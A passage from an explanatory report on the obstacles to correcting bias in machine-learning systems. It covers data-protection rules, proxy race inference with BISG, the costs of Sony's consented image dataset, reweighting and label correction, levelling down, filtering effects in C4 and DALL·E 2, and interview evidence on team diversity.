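- record why it needed this data and why nothing else would have worked.

The ban on access by other parties could make it difficult to hire an outside auditor, and small companies are the most likely to need one. A model that passes a test can become biased again after retraining, and the deletion rule may leave the company without the data to retest it.

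Article 4a's wider exception allows many companies to use sensitive data to look for bias, but it explicitly creates no obligation to do so. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus delays the high-risk rules for many systems until 2027 or 2028. As of late 2026, few companies therefore have to look for bias.

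In January 2026, European data-protection authorities recommended that the exception cover only strictly necessary processing and that the law define its scope clearly, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict-necessity standard. A separate proposal, not yet law, would amend the GDPR itself. EU member states agreed on their position on it in October 2026, Tomas Rudl reported on the German news site netzpolitik.org under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus*.

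Article 4a removes one reason for a company's lawyers to refuse a request, but it does not address the fear of lawsuits or users' reluctance to answer. Andrus and colleagues predicted that relaxing data protection alone would leave many obstacles in place.

### Rules in the United States

US rules on collecting demographic data depended more on the product than on the type of data, at least when Andrus and colleagues held their interviews. Lenders had to collect the data for mortgages, but the law largely barred them from collecting it for other kinds of credit. Regulators applied anti-discrimination standards to both kinds of lending.

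Employers record sex and race or ethnicity for a government form, the EEO-1, and practitioners who built hiring tools could often use this data. They also had a clear test, the "80 per cent rule", a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. The hiring model clearly fails this test because it picks women at half the rate of men. Practitioners in this field were among the few who felt confident about correcting bias, although one complained that the form's categories dated from the 1960s.

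A clear rule did not always help the people who built the model. In finance, a separate compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back to the engineers if it discriminated. The engineers never saw the demographic data, partly so that they could not design a model to pass the test. As a result, they knew little about how their models affected different groups.

### Errors from names and addresses

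Lenders that cannot ask about race often infer it. Andrus and colleagues found that they followed a US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, according to the US census, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

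Suppose that there are only two groups, and that 70 per cent of people with a certain surname are White and 30 per cent are Black. Suppose also that one in 10,000 White people and four in 10,000 Black people live in a particular area. The weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black, so the estimated chance that a person with that surname in that area is Black is 1.2 out of 1.9, or about 63 per cent. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

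*STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to BISG, reports that BISG got the race of 15.1 per cent of Florida voters wrong. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a paper on measuring bias at LinkedIn, notes that BISG may be less accurate for younger people, possibly because the census data is old.

*STRATA* cites research that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. These errors are not random and can distort a gap in either direction, whereas random errors would make it look smaller, as in the hiring example.

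Two hypothetical districts have 1,000 loan applicants each. In the north, 900 are White and 100 are Black; in the south, the numbers are reversed. An auditor who has only addresses counts everyone in the north as White and everyone in the south as Black, which is correct for 90 per cent of applicants. One lender approves 80 per cent of applicants from the north and 40 per cent from the south, regardless of race. Another approves 80 per cent of White applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants, regardless of where they live.

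| | Lender that decides by district | Lender that decides by race |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 76% | 80% |
| Black applicants approved | 44% | 40% |
| True gap | 32 points | 40 points |
| Northern applicants approved | 80% | 76% |
| Southern applicants approved | 40% | 44% |
| Gap the auditor measures | 40 points | 32 points |

The auditor overstates the gap at the first lender and understates it at the second, the one that discriminates by race. The proxy is equally accurate in both cases. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) demonstrates the overstatement with simulated data in which people of different races in the same place have the same incomes. It finds that the overstatement shrinks as the income difference between neighbours of different races grows.

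Real audits have also erred in both directions. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) summarises studies in which BISG overestimated gaps and others in which it underestimated them. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which proxy errors changed the measured gap in approvals by up to 43 per cent. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites earlier work to make the point that a more accurate proxy won't necessarily make the measured gap more accurate.

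*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) states the problem more precisely. The usual estimates are biased unless the outcome is independent of race once the auditor accounts for surname, address and other recorded facts. A lender that treats Black and White neighbours with the same surname differently breaks this condition, so the method can mislead an auditor in the very case they most want to catch.

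According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, a newer method, BIRDiE, instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who match on location and other recorded facts. This may be reasonable for a lender that looks only at income and debts, but it would fail for managers who react to the name on an application.

Some practitioners refuse to infer demographic attributes, however accurate the inference might be. One told Andrus and colleagues that their organisation would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent. Others used rough proxies, such as a customer's subscription tier for wealth, and treated a large gap between groups only as a reason to investigate. Using a proxy this way is safer than using it to estimate the gap precisely, but a small measured gap would still be poor evidence that a product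 is fair.

### What a careful dataset costs

Collecting the data properly avoids these errors, and Sony has published what that cost. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. The people pictured consented, reported their own pronouns and ancestry, and may withdraw at any time. Sony required its vendors to pay them at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment was 12 times that.

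Sony bought 28,703 images from three vendors for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. It kept 10,318 of them for the dataset, at a cost of about $30 per image kept. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, raising the total to about $74 per image. The project also involved 25 researchers, engineers and managers, who worked on it at least part-time over two to three years. The team writes in *FHIBE*, a post named after the dataset, that it had not expected established good practice to be so difficult to apply.

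Xiang and colleagues offer the dataset for testing models, not for training them. LAION-400M, one of the scraped collections whose creators Orr and Crawford interviewed, contains 400 million images. At $30 per image, a collection of that size would cost $12 billion. The price per image would surely fall with scale, but it would have to fall very far to make such a collection affordable. Xiang and colleagues mention another dataset, GeoDE, which cost $1.08 per image, not counting researchers' time, as an example of how much cheaper data can be when it does not involve people.

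Sony's detailed records made it possible to find the causes of bias, which product teams find hard to do. Three face-verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the models handle different hairstyles better, without having to collect more pictures of women. In another test, Sony's images and an older dataset gave opposite results about which skin tones a person-detection model handled better. Much of the difference came from how much of the body was visible. Among images that showed most of the body, the gap between skin tones was no longer statistically significant.

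Even this dataset has gaps. About 45 per cent of the images come from Africa and 41 per cent from Asia and Oceania, which reverses the shortage that Zhao and colleagues' interviewee described, but only 4.4 per cent, about 450 images, come from Europe. When Xiang and colleagues grouped the images by each combination of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, half of the 1,234 groups had nine images or fewer. Many models also did better on these images than on scraped ones, probably because people who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. A good score on this dataset may therefore overstate a model's performance.

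The interviews and the benchmark are not independent. Alice Xiang of Sony AI co-authored the benchmark and the studies by Andrus and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, and Sony funded the Zhao study. Still, the benchmark's costs are a different kind of evidence from practitioners' recollections, and they make the complaints about money easier to believe.

Sony asked participants whether they had a disability, and answering was optional, but for privacy reasons it publishes only the totals. Developers can use the images to compare a model's performance across age groups or skin tones, but not to find out whether it fails on disabled people.

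## What happens when biased data is corrected

Most product teams that tried to correct a bias collected more data. Reweighting costs much less, because the team keeps the rows it has and changes only how much each row counts in training. The standard weights, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed, compare how often a group and an outcome occur together with how often they would if the two were unrelated. For group *a* and label *y*, the weight is:

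w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Suppose a small company has records of 100 applicants, and its managers hired 42 of 70 men and 8 of 30 women. The hiring rate is 60 per cent for men, 27 per cent for women and 50 per cent overall. If sex and hiring were unrelated, hired women would make up 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, of the records. They make up 8 per cent, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.15 / 0.08, or 1.88.

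| | Number in the record | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 42 | 0.83 | 35 |
| Rejected men | 28 | 1.25 | 35 |
| Hired women | 8 | 1.88 | 15 |
| Rejected women | 22 | 0.68 | 15 |

Both weighted hiring rates are now 50 per cent, but the model still has only eight hired women to learn from. If three of them happened to attend the same college, the model may treat that college as a sign of ability, and the weights nearly double the effect of the coincidence. The 22 rejected women also keep their labels, so a capable woman whom the managers turned away still counts as a failure. And the company can't calculate the weights unless it has recorded each applicant's sex.

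The weights can also make correct labels count for less. In the earlier record of 10,000 applicants, where 30 per cent of each sex could do the job, reweighting sets both hiring rates at 27 per cent. That is much closer to the truth for women but too low for men.

### When reweighting adds errors

This problem is worse when the groups really differ. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated populations in which every label was correct. In one, a minority made up 20 per cent of the population, and 13.5 per cent of its members had the condition the model was meant to detect, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. A standard statistical model missed 30.7 per cent of the minority's cases before reweighting and 36.8 per cent afterwards, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

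The correction narrowed the gap between the two groups' miss rates, the usual measure of success, from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of that improvement came from missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen nothing wrong.

Reweighting pulls each group's predictions towards the base rate for the whole population. That rate is close to the larger group's, so the smaller group's predictions move more. When the majority had the higher base rate, reweighting raised its miss rate by only 2 points and lowered the minority's by 11.2 points.

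Whether reweighting helps therefore depends on why the recorded rates differ. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which mothers from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened. If the records omit many of these mothers' cases, their recorded rate is too low and reweighting may partly correct it. If the records are accurate and these mothers do have a higher rate, reweighting will hide real cases.

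### More data for one group

If more data from a group makes a model fairer, removing that data should make it less fair. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tried this in eight tests on medical images and tables of personal data. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, left the test data unchanged, and measured the gap in true positive rates between groups. In a separate experiment, they kept the whole group and changed a fifth of its positive labels to negative, as if managers had rejected one in five of the women they hired.

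| Prediction and groups compared | Gap with the original data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| High income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 |
| No reoffending, by ethnicity | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Low crime rate, by ethnicity | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
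| Good credit, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Skin condition, by skin tone | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

*Gaps in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.*

Removing four-fifths of the group never changed the gap by more than 3 points. Changing a fifth of the positive labels widened the gap in seven of the eight tests, although only four of the increases were statistically significant. In the income data by sex, changing the labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman did. A likely reason is that a model can learn much about women from data on men if the same facts predict income for both, but it learns a false difference from wrong labels.

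Label bias did the most harm when the other columns revealed which group a person belonged to, because the model could then apply the false pattern to that group alone. Deleting the most revealing columns reduced this harm.

Ceccon and colleagues also argue that if some labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. In six of the eight tests with changed labels, the gap was smaller without the group, but in five of those six the difference was within the margin of error. The results support checking labels before collecting more rows more strongly than they support leaving the group out. The credit data has only 1,000 rows, so small effects could have gone unnoticed there.

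*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) reports that more representative datasets rarely produced fairer models. If one group's outcomes are harder to predict, adding more rows about that group may not be enough, and the solution may be a more complex model or additional columns. For example, if hiring records don't include why people left their previous jobs, adding ten thousand more rows won't let the model identify which applicants had stopped work to look after children.

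More data is more likely to help with images. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, point out that large image models fit their training pictures almost perfectly, so any gap between groups comes mainly from errors on new pictures. More varied training pictures reduce these errors. Zietlow and colleagues recommend testing the model on new pictures, collecting more data for whichever group does worst, then repeating the process. The image-captioning teams that collected more pictures may therefore have had a better remedy than a team with a biased hiring record would.

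### What filters remove

The dataset builder who complained about losing African-American vernacular to filters had good reason. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) measured this effect in C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. C4's creators dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions.

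The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. It was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 per cent belonged to clusters of largely sexual content, while other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

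These percentages are estimates, because a program trained on tweets and US census data assigned the dialects. If they are right, the blocklist was not the main reason for the shortage. African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the documents left in C4 and, judging by the removal rates, only about 0.11 per cent before filtering.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a similar problem with an image generator released in 2022. The company filtered out violent and sexual pictures, and set the filter to remove anything doubtful. This cut captions containing "woman" by 14 per cent and those containing "man" by 6 per cent. In a test with an earlier model, the prompt "a ceo" produced mostly men before filtering and almost only men afterwards. OpenAI suspected that the image collection showed women in more sexualised contexts and that the filter might be biased. Its *DALL·E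 3 System Card* gives much the same explanation for a later model.

To correct the new bias, OpenAI trained a program to estimate whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. OpenAI then gave a weight of four to any picture that was four times as likely to come from the unfiltered one. After the weighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" differed from their original values by only about 1 per cent. OpenAI did not need to record the sex of anyone in the pictures, because it still had the unfiltered collection for comparison. The method removed only the bias that the filter had added, so the model was still as biased towards men as the original pictures were.

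### Synthetic data

Zietlow and colleagues got better results from artificial images than skeptical dataset builders might expect. They used an image generator to blend each celebrity photograph with similar ones, producing new faces with the same label. They repeatedly tested the model and added new faces for whichever group it performed worst on.

With four groups, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent. Adding artificial faces without targeting the worst-served group barely changed that group's accuracy. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) adds that the best mix need not contain equal numbers from each group, and that differences between artificial and real examples can introduce a new bias.

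A generator also needs data to learn from. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) describes successes that depended on outside information, such as additional image collections. If a company trained a generator only on its eight hired women, the artificial applicants would be variations on those eight. One method in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) trains a separate generator for each group on 100 real images. Even Sony's carefully built dataset has far fewer than 100 images for many of its most narrowly defined groups.

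Artificial data may be more useful for finding bias than for correcting it. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) generated medical images to test a diagnostic model on rare combinations of sex, race and age. For combinations with 6 to 47 real test images, the generated images reduced the error in estimating the model's performance by 69 per cent.

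Small test sets can be misleading. For one rare combination, the model scored 0.878 on 51 real images but 0.783 on 211. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. A team with only the 51 images could have concluded that the model worked well for this group.

### Changing the labels

None of these methods corrects a wrong label. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a survey, describes a common method for correcting labels, called massaging. A model first ranks people by how likely they are to have a positive label, without using the demographic attribute. In a hiring record, the team would then mark the highest-ranked rejected women as hired and an equal number of the lowest-ranked hired men as rejected, until women and men had the same hiring rate.

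For the company with 100 applicants, this would mean changing seven women's labels to hired and seven men's to not hired, leaving 15 of 30 women and 35 of 70 men marked as hired. The rates are the same as with reweighting, but the model now has 15 positive examples of women instead of eight. However, seven of those 15 are guesses, and seven men whom the managers hired now count as failures, whether or not they were good at the job.

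Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, tested a method for correcting biased labels on artificial data. They found that 86.7 per cent of its corrections were right, compared with 71.9 per cent for a simpler method. They could measure this only because they knew the true labels. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) describes corrupting the labels in existing datasets and trying to restore them, but warns that nobody can determine what the unbiased labels would have been.

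*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes an older approach, which uses weights to imitate training on the true labels. It assumes that whoever assigned the labels may have been biased but was otherwise trying to be accurate, which a team may be unable to check. New evidence about the applicants would be more reliable than recalculating the old labels. Sometimes a team can also choose a different outcome to predict, as researchers did with a US health-care algorithm that had used cost as a proxy for illness.

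### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. The second is called levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to it most strongly when one group's loss doesn't help the other.

In a hypothetical example, a lung-cancer screening system misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once they decide they can't accept any more false alarms, they could still close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. More white patients' cancers would then go undetected, and no Black patient would be better off.

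Fairness methods tend to raise one group's rate and lower the other's because most fairness measures require only that the two rates be equal, whether high or low. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets this requirement. Changing the predictions a model is least certain about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases, so the most accurate model usually moves the two rates toward each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits. They also note that developers often report only the gap between the rates, which doesn't show that one group has become worse off.

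Correcting bias in tables of personal data often helps the disadvantaged group and hurts the favoured one. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight bias-correction methods to 32 prediction tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the share of the favoured group that got a good outcome fell significantly in 133, and the disadvantaged group's share rose in 164. With reweighting, the favoured group's average share fell from 48.9 to 44.6 per cent, and the disadvantaged group's rose from 34.8 to 38.5 per cent.

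Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade and distinguish it from levelling down, because the disadvantaged group gained. The trade is unavoidable if a company has a fixed number of jobs, but not if a bank can make more loans. When Chen and colleagues applied the strongest method to the disadvantaged group alone, that group gained without a loss to the other. The overall share of good outcomes was only about 1 percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone.

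Results for images have been worse. In 2022 Zietlow and colleagues found that every existing method they tested lowered accuracy even for the group that was already doing worst. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, tuning each method separately for each dataset. Their results cover 90 combinations of method and dataset:

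| Change from well-tuned ordinary training | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 29 |
| Worse-served group did better, better-served group did worse | 9 |
| Both groups did worse | 39 |
| Better-served group did better, worse-served group did worse | 13 |

Not all of the 39 are cases of levelling down, because in some the gap also widened. A clear case of levelling down comes from a method that penalises gaps during training. On the celebrity photographs, it narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.8 to 5.9 points, but accuracy for the worse-served group also fell, from 83.8 to 83.2 per cent.

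Only one method, randomly altering the training pictures by, for example, rotating them or changing their colours, improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. Nobody designed it with fairness in mind. Tan and colleagues credit it with consistent gains in parity, but their averages show that the accuracy gap widened slightly on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group gained more. A team that looked only at the gap would have rejected a method that improved results for both groups.

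### Correcting models that other companies trained

Most of these methods require access to the training data or the model's inner workings, which a team building on another company's language model may not have. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared traditional methods with corrections made only through a language model's instructions and the examples given to it. The traditional methods consistently did better on real tables of data. A company that ranks applicants from a table would therefore have a better chance of correcting bias if it used its own conventional model. The comparison doesn't cover chatbots, which a conventional model can't replace.

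A larger model isn't necessarily fairer either. Tan and colleagues also tested several sizes of models that answer questions about pictures. From the smallest model to the largest, the average accuracy gap between groups rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points in the LLaVA-1.6 family but fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points in Google's Gemma 3 family. Although newer models have replaced both families, the comparison is a reason to test each model before paying for a bigger one.

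*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, found no standard benchmark for bias corrections in image generators, so there is little basis for comparing them. Researchers often choose their own measures, which can hide damage to other qualities, such as how good the image is or how closely it follows the prompt. According to the survey, changing the prompt is cheap, while retraining addresses the causes of bias but can be prohibitively expensive.

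### Which obstacles the experiments confirm

The experiments largely support practitioners' fear of side effects. They also show why teams have trouble choosing a remedy, since the same weights can correct one record and damage another. The shortage of demographic data is also a real obstacle, because nearly all the methods that target a particular group require knowing who belongs to it, and a team can't detect levelling down without each group's results. OpenAI's weights and the random picture alterations are exceptions, but a team would still need demographic data to check whether they had helped every group.

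The case for collecting more data first is weaker than its popularity suggests, at least for tabular data. A team that suspects problems with its labels should check a sample before paying for thousands of new rows. Product teams complained that they had to guess how much data to collect, but the amount may not have been the main problem for some of them.

The experiments also suggest that fairness does not always reduce performance. In almost a third of Tan and colleagues' combinations, both groups did better than with ordinary training. Many of the practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, however, dropped fairness when it seemed to compete with performance. Most specialised methods did not reliably beat carefully tuned ordinary training, so a team may not need special fairness tools. But tuning means training many versions of a model, and Tan and colleagues used more than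 10,000 hours of computing on high-end chips for their comparison. The pet-care start-up could not have afforded even a small part of that computing.

The researchers in these experiments had already decided to correct the bias and had time to do it, so they didn't face deadlines or a lack of authority. When they had changed the labels themselves, they also knew which ones were wrong. A working team has to find out whether a group's recorded rate of depression is low because fewer of its members are ill or because fewer were screened. The records alone may not show which, but a midwife or a mother who was never screened might know.

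## What practitioners say about team composition

Practitioners who favour diverse teams argue that people notice different problems because they have lived and worked in different ways. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, published in March 2026, gives a full account of this view. For the paper, De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a large software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. One project translated Brazilian Sign Language into text, another recognised faces for a cosmetics company, a third built predictive models for an oil and gas company, and the fourth tried out language models in education.

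The researchers sorted the answers into six roles that diversity can play:

- It helps a team find bias, because colleagues question different assumptions. Two interviewees said that teams of mixed gender had noticed defaults based on men's experience.
- It encourages empathy. One interviewee said that developers often focus on deadlines and technical results until the social consequences become personal.
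- It counters systemic discrimination. Another interviewee said that computer-vision systems often struggle with dark-skinned people, and that a team without racial diversity may be slow to recognise and fix this.
- It makes decisions more inclusive. One project deliberately included people with reduced mobility or visible conditions on the team, and an interviewee credited this with producing fairer training data.
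- It combines different kinds of expertise. One team revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, and other visible skin conditions.
- It acts as a safeguard, because more people share the job of questioning the data. One interviewee said that without real diversity, even formal ethics reviews could become superficial.

These roles overlap, and so does the evidence for them. The same interviewee appears in the evidence for five of the six.

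In the most concrete example, having a deaf colleague led a team to reconsider the assumptions behind its product's design and how people would interact with it. The team had treated accessibility as a side issue. Another interviewee said having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked". A third said that without deaf colleagues, the team would have spent a lot of effort and money trying to understand the problem.

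These accounts are good evidence that a colleague's background can change a design. They leave out what the team changed and whether the product then worked better for deaf users. The project was probably the sign-language translator, in which case the colleague's experience was also close to professional expertise. The company could perhaps have gotten some of it by paying deaf testers, just as the image-captioning team could have paid people in Taiwan to identify celebrities.

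Many of the other remarks are about hypothetical teams. One interviewee said that an all-white team might have nobody sensitive enough to notice racial bias. This is a reasonable prediction, but the interviewee wasn't describing a bias that such a team had missed. The researchers had no comparison team and did not count the biases that each team found, so they could not tell whether a less diverse team would have done worse. Researchers have run experiments on team composition to try to answer that question.

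### One set of interviews, three papers

The same interviews appear in at least two other papers. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024) lists "diverse team integration" as one of five ways practitioners deal with bias. The paper uses "fairness debt" to mean the future burden, much of it on society, created by shortcuts that leave a system unfair.

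*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, August 2026) lists homogeneous team composition as one of six "bias smells", or warning signs of bias. Programmers use "code smell" for a pattern, such as the same code copied into several places, that suggests a deeper fault without proving one. The other five bias smells are oversimplified context, imbalanced data, inadequate metrics, ad hoc testing and a lack of awareness of how users differ.

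These three papers all describe the same four projects, using interviews the researchers held between 1 June and 5 July 2024, so their agreement does not come from three separate studies.

| | *Preliminary Insights* | *The Role of Team Diversity* | *Bias Smells* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2024 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Participants | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| Length of interviews | 23 to 42 minutes | 23 to 42 minutes | 17 to 35 minutes |
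| Total audio | Over 3 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes | About 6 hours |
| Finding on teams | One of five ways to deal with bias | Six roles of diversity | One of six warning signs |

The two 2026 papers have identical tables of participants, with 16 men, eight women and one non-binary person, 20 of the 25 white. *Bias Smells* illustrates the warning sign about teams with four quotations, all of which closely match quotations in the March paper that appear under different participant numbers. The three papers therefore amount to one body of evidence from 25 people at one company.

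*Bias Smells* adds some new material. A researcher followed two of the company's Slack groups, with 77 and 30 members, and the research team read testing documents from the oil and gas project. These sources could show whether practitioners raised team composition without an interviewer present, but the section on homogeneous teams quotes only interviews.

The figures for the recordings are also hard to reconcile. Three of the 25 participants answered a written questionnaire, which leaves 22 interviews. At 23 minutes or more each, the interviews would total over eight hours, but the March paper reports only 4 hours 49 minutes of recordings. Some interviews may have gone unrecorded, though the paper doesn't report this.

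The papers do not name the company, but they cite a press report that attributes the sign-language translator to Lenovo and CESAR, a Brazilian innovation hub. One co-author of the 2024 paper gives CESAR as his affiliation. The researchers therefore had unusually good access, but interviewees may have been reluctant to criticise their teams in front of people with ties to their employer.

The warning sign covers teams whose members have similar demographic backgrounds, professional experience or lived experience, so almost any team could count as homogeneous in some respect. Nobody has yet tested whether teams with this sign produce more biased systems, and de Souza Santos and colleagues describe all six signs as preliminary.

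### What the interviewers asked

The interview guide in the March paper includes some leading questions. Interviewers asked participants to "share an example of when team diversity helped identify a bias", then an example of when it helped mitigate one. They also asked whether team diversity had helped address each of eight types of bias. The guide has no matching request for an example of a diverse team missing a bias, or of diversity making the work harder.

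De Souza Santos and colleagues call their framing neutral, and one question did ask about "any impact" of having a diverse team. But they acknowledge that participants were not anonymous and may have given socially desirable answers. No participant reported conflict or tension related to diversity, although the researchers cite other studies in which mixed software teams had communication problems, discomfort and conflict.

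Interviews can miss such problems. *The Role of Social Identity in Shaping Biases Against Minorities* (Sultana, Cavaletto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 40 per cent of survey respondents reported unfair treatment, but nobody mentioned gender discrimination in interviews.

The interview guide in *Bias Smells* has questions about signs of bias, shortcuts and ways to correct problems, but none about who is on the team. That omission is not good evidence that practitioners raised homogeneous teams unprompted, because the two papers apparently draw on the same interviews, and the March guide includes repeated questions about diversity. The researchers revised their questions between rounds, so each paper may print only part of what they asked.

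Practitioners' answers also depended on what they were asked. For the 2024 paper, de Souza Santos and colleagues studied how practitioners identify bias and found four methods: comparing the model's output with reality, comparing results between demographic groups, examining the training data and watching how the model behaves in tests. None of these requires a colleague from a particular group. One interviewee said the team realised the importance of diversity when its model recognised only actions performed by white people. In that case, the team seems to have noticed the bias because the model failed, and to have come to value diversity afterwards.

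A less leading approach would be to ask each person to describe the last bias their team found, who noticed it and how. If people repeatedly named colleagues from under-represented groups as the ones who noticed, the evidence that team composition makes a difference would be much stronger.

### Diverse data and diverse teams

Surveys can reach people at more companies, though the one from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is small. Malik and colleagues received 61 responses between October and December 2024. Of the respondents, 67 per cent said a diverse and inclusive team reduces bias in AI, 59 per cent said it leads to more thorough problem-solving, and 10 per cent said it has little or no effect.

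More respondents said that diverse data reduces bias (87 per cent, or 53 people) than said the same of diverse teams (67 per cent). But only 41 per cent, or about 25 people, reported that their organisations audit datasets for bias.

This suggests that many organisations don't act on what their staff believe, but the two figures measure different things. An organisation can diversify its data without a formal audit, and 54 per cent of respondents said theirs gathers data from a wide range of demographics. Junior staff may also not know about other departments' audits. The gap still fits the claim about obstacles, since 49 per cent of respondents named the lack of complete and accurate demographic data as a problem. The most common practice for diverse datasets, at 62 per cent, was anonymising data, which can remove the attributes an audit needs.

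The questionnaire made it easy to agree that diverse teams help. Its answer options were four benefits, "minimal or no impact", "not sure" and "other", so someone who thought that diversity caused problems would have had to type this under "other". Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that the volunteers were more likely than most practitioners to care about the subject. Even a random sample of 61 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 67 per cent figure.

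The sample is too small for comparisons within it to show much. Malik and colleagues observe that 67 per cent of the sceptics about diverse teams were men, but that is four people out of six, and 67 per cent of all respondents were also men.

Practitioners gave a different impression when researchers worded the question about identity differently. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners about ethical issues in general, including privacy and accessibility, and asked whether employees' identities, such as race, gender or disability, affect how they prioritise ethical issues in their employer's software. About two-thirds of the 180 who answered thought not. Of the 180, 43 per cent chose "definitely not" and only 4 per cent chose "definitely yes".

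These results don't flatly contradict the CSIRO survey. "Diverse teams reduce bias" sounds like praise, while "identity affects priorities" can sound like an accusation that colleagues are not objective. Olson and colleagues suggest that respondents may be unaware of how background shapes ethical views. Or respondents may have watched their colleagues and seen no such effect. Either way, practitioners' support for the claim that team composition matters depends heavily on how researchers phrase it.

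### Experts, lawyers and testers

Practitioners can also describe who helps them with bias without mentioning diversity. *What Do AI/ML Practitioners Think About AI/ML Bias?* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) reports on 22 interviews, apparently the same ones used for *Navigating Fairness*. These practitioners have no evident connection with the Brazilian company, so their answers are a useful check on the three papers about it.

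Eight of the 22 participants credited colleagues in other roles, such as lawyers, senior engineers and testers. Seven credited experts in the field where the model would be used. An engineer with no medical training said that some features "I never thought about could cause bias", so the team consulted doctors and professors. Three participants pointed to practitioners' own skills and good practice, and two pointed to feedback from users.

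Nobody in the published results credited a colleague's sex, ethnicity or disability. The results support professional diversity more directly than the Brazilian interviews support demographic diversity, because the practitioners named particular kinds of people and what they knew. But the results aren't evidence that demographic background makes no difference. People tend to answer with job titles when asked who helps them at work, and 17 of the 22 interviewees were men, who may have had few chances to notice what a female colleague would have added.

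Much of this help also came from outside the team. The doctors and professors worked at other institutions, and another engineer described an internal ethics group that had to approve the model after training. A company could arrange either kind of help without changing who builds the model. But an expert who sees only the finished model can't prevent a bad choice of data, so Pant and colleagues recommend involving experts from the time the problem is defined.

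### Who can act on a concern

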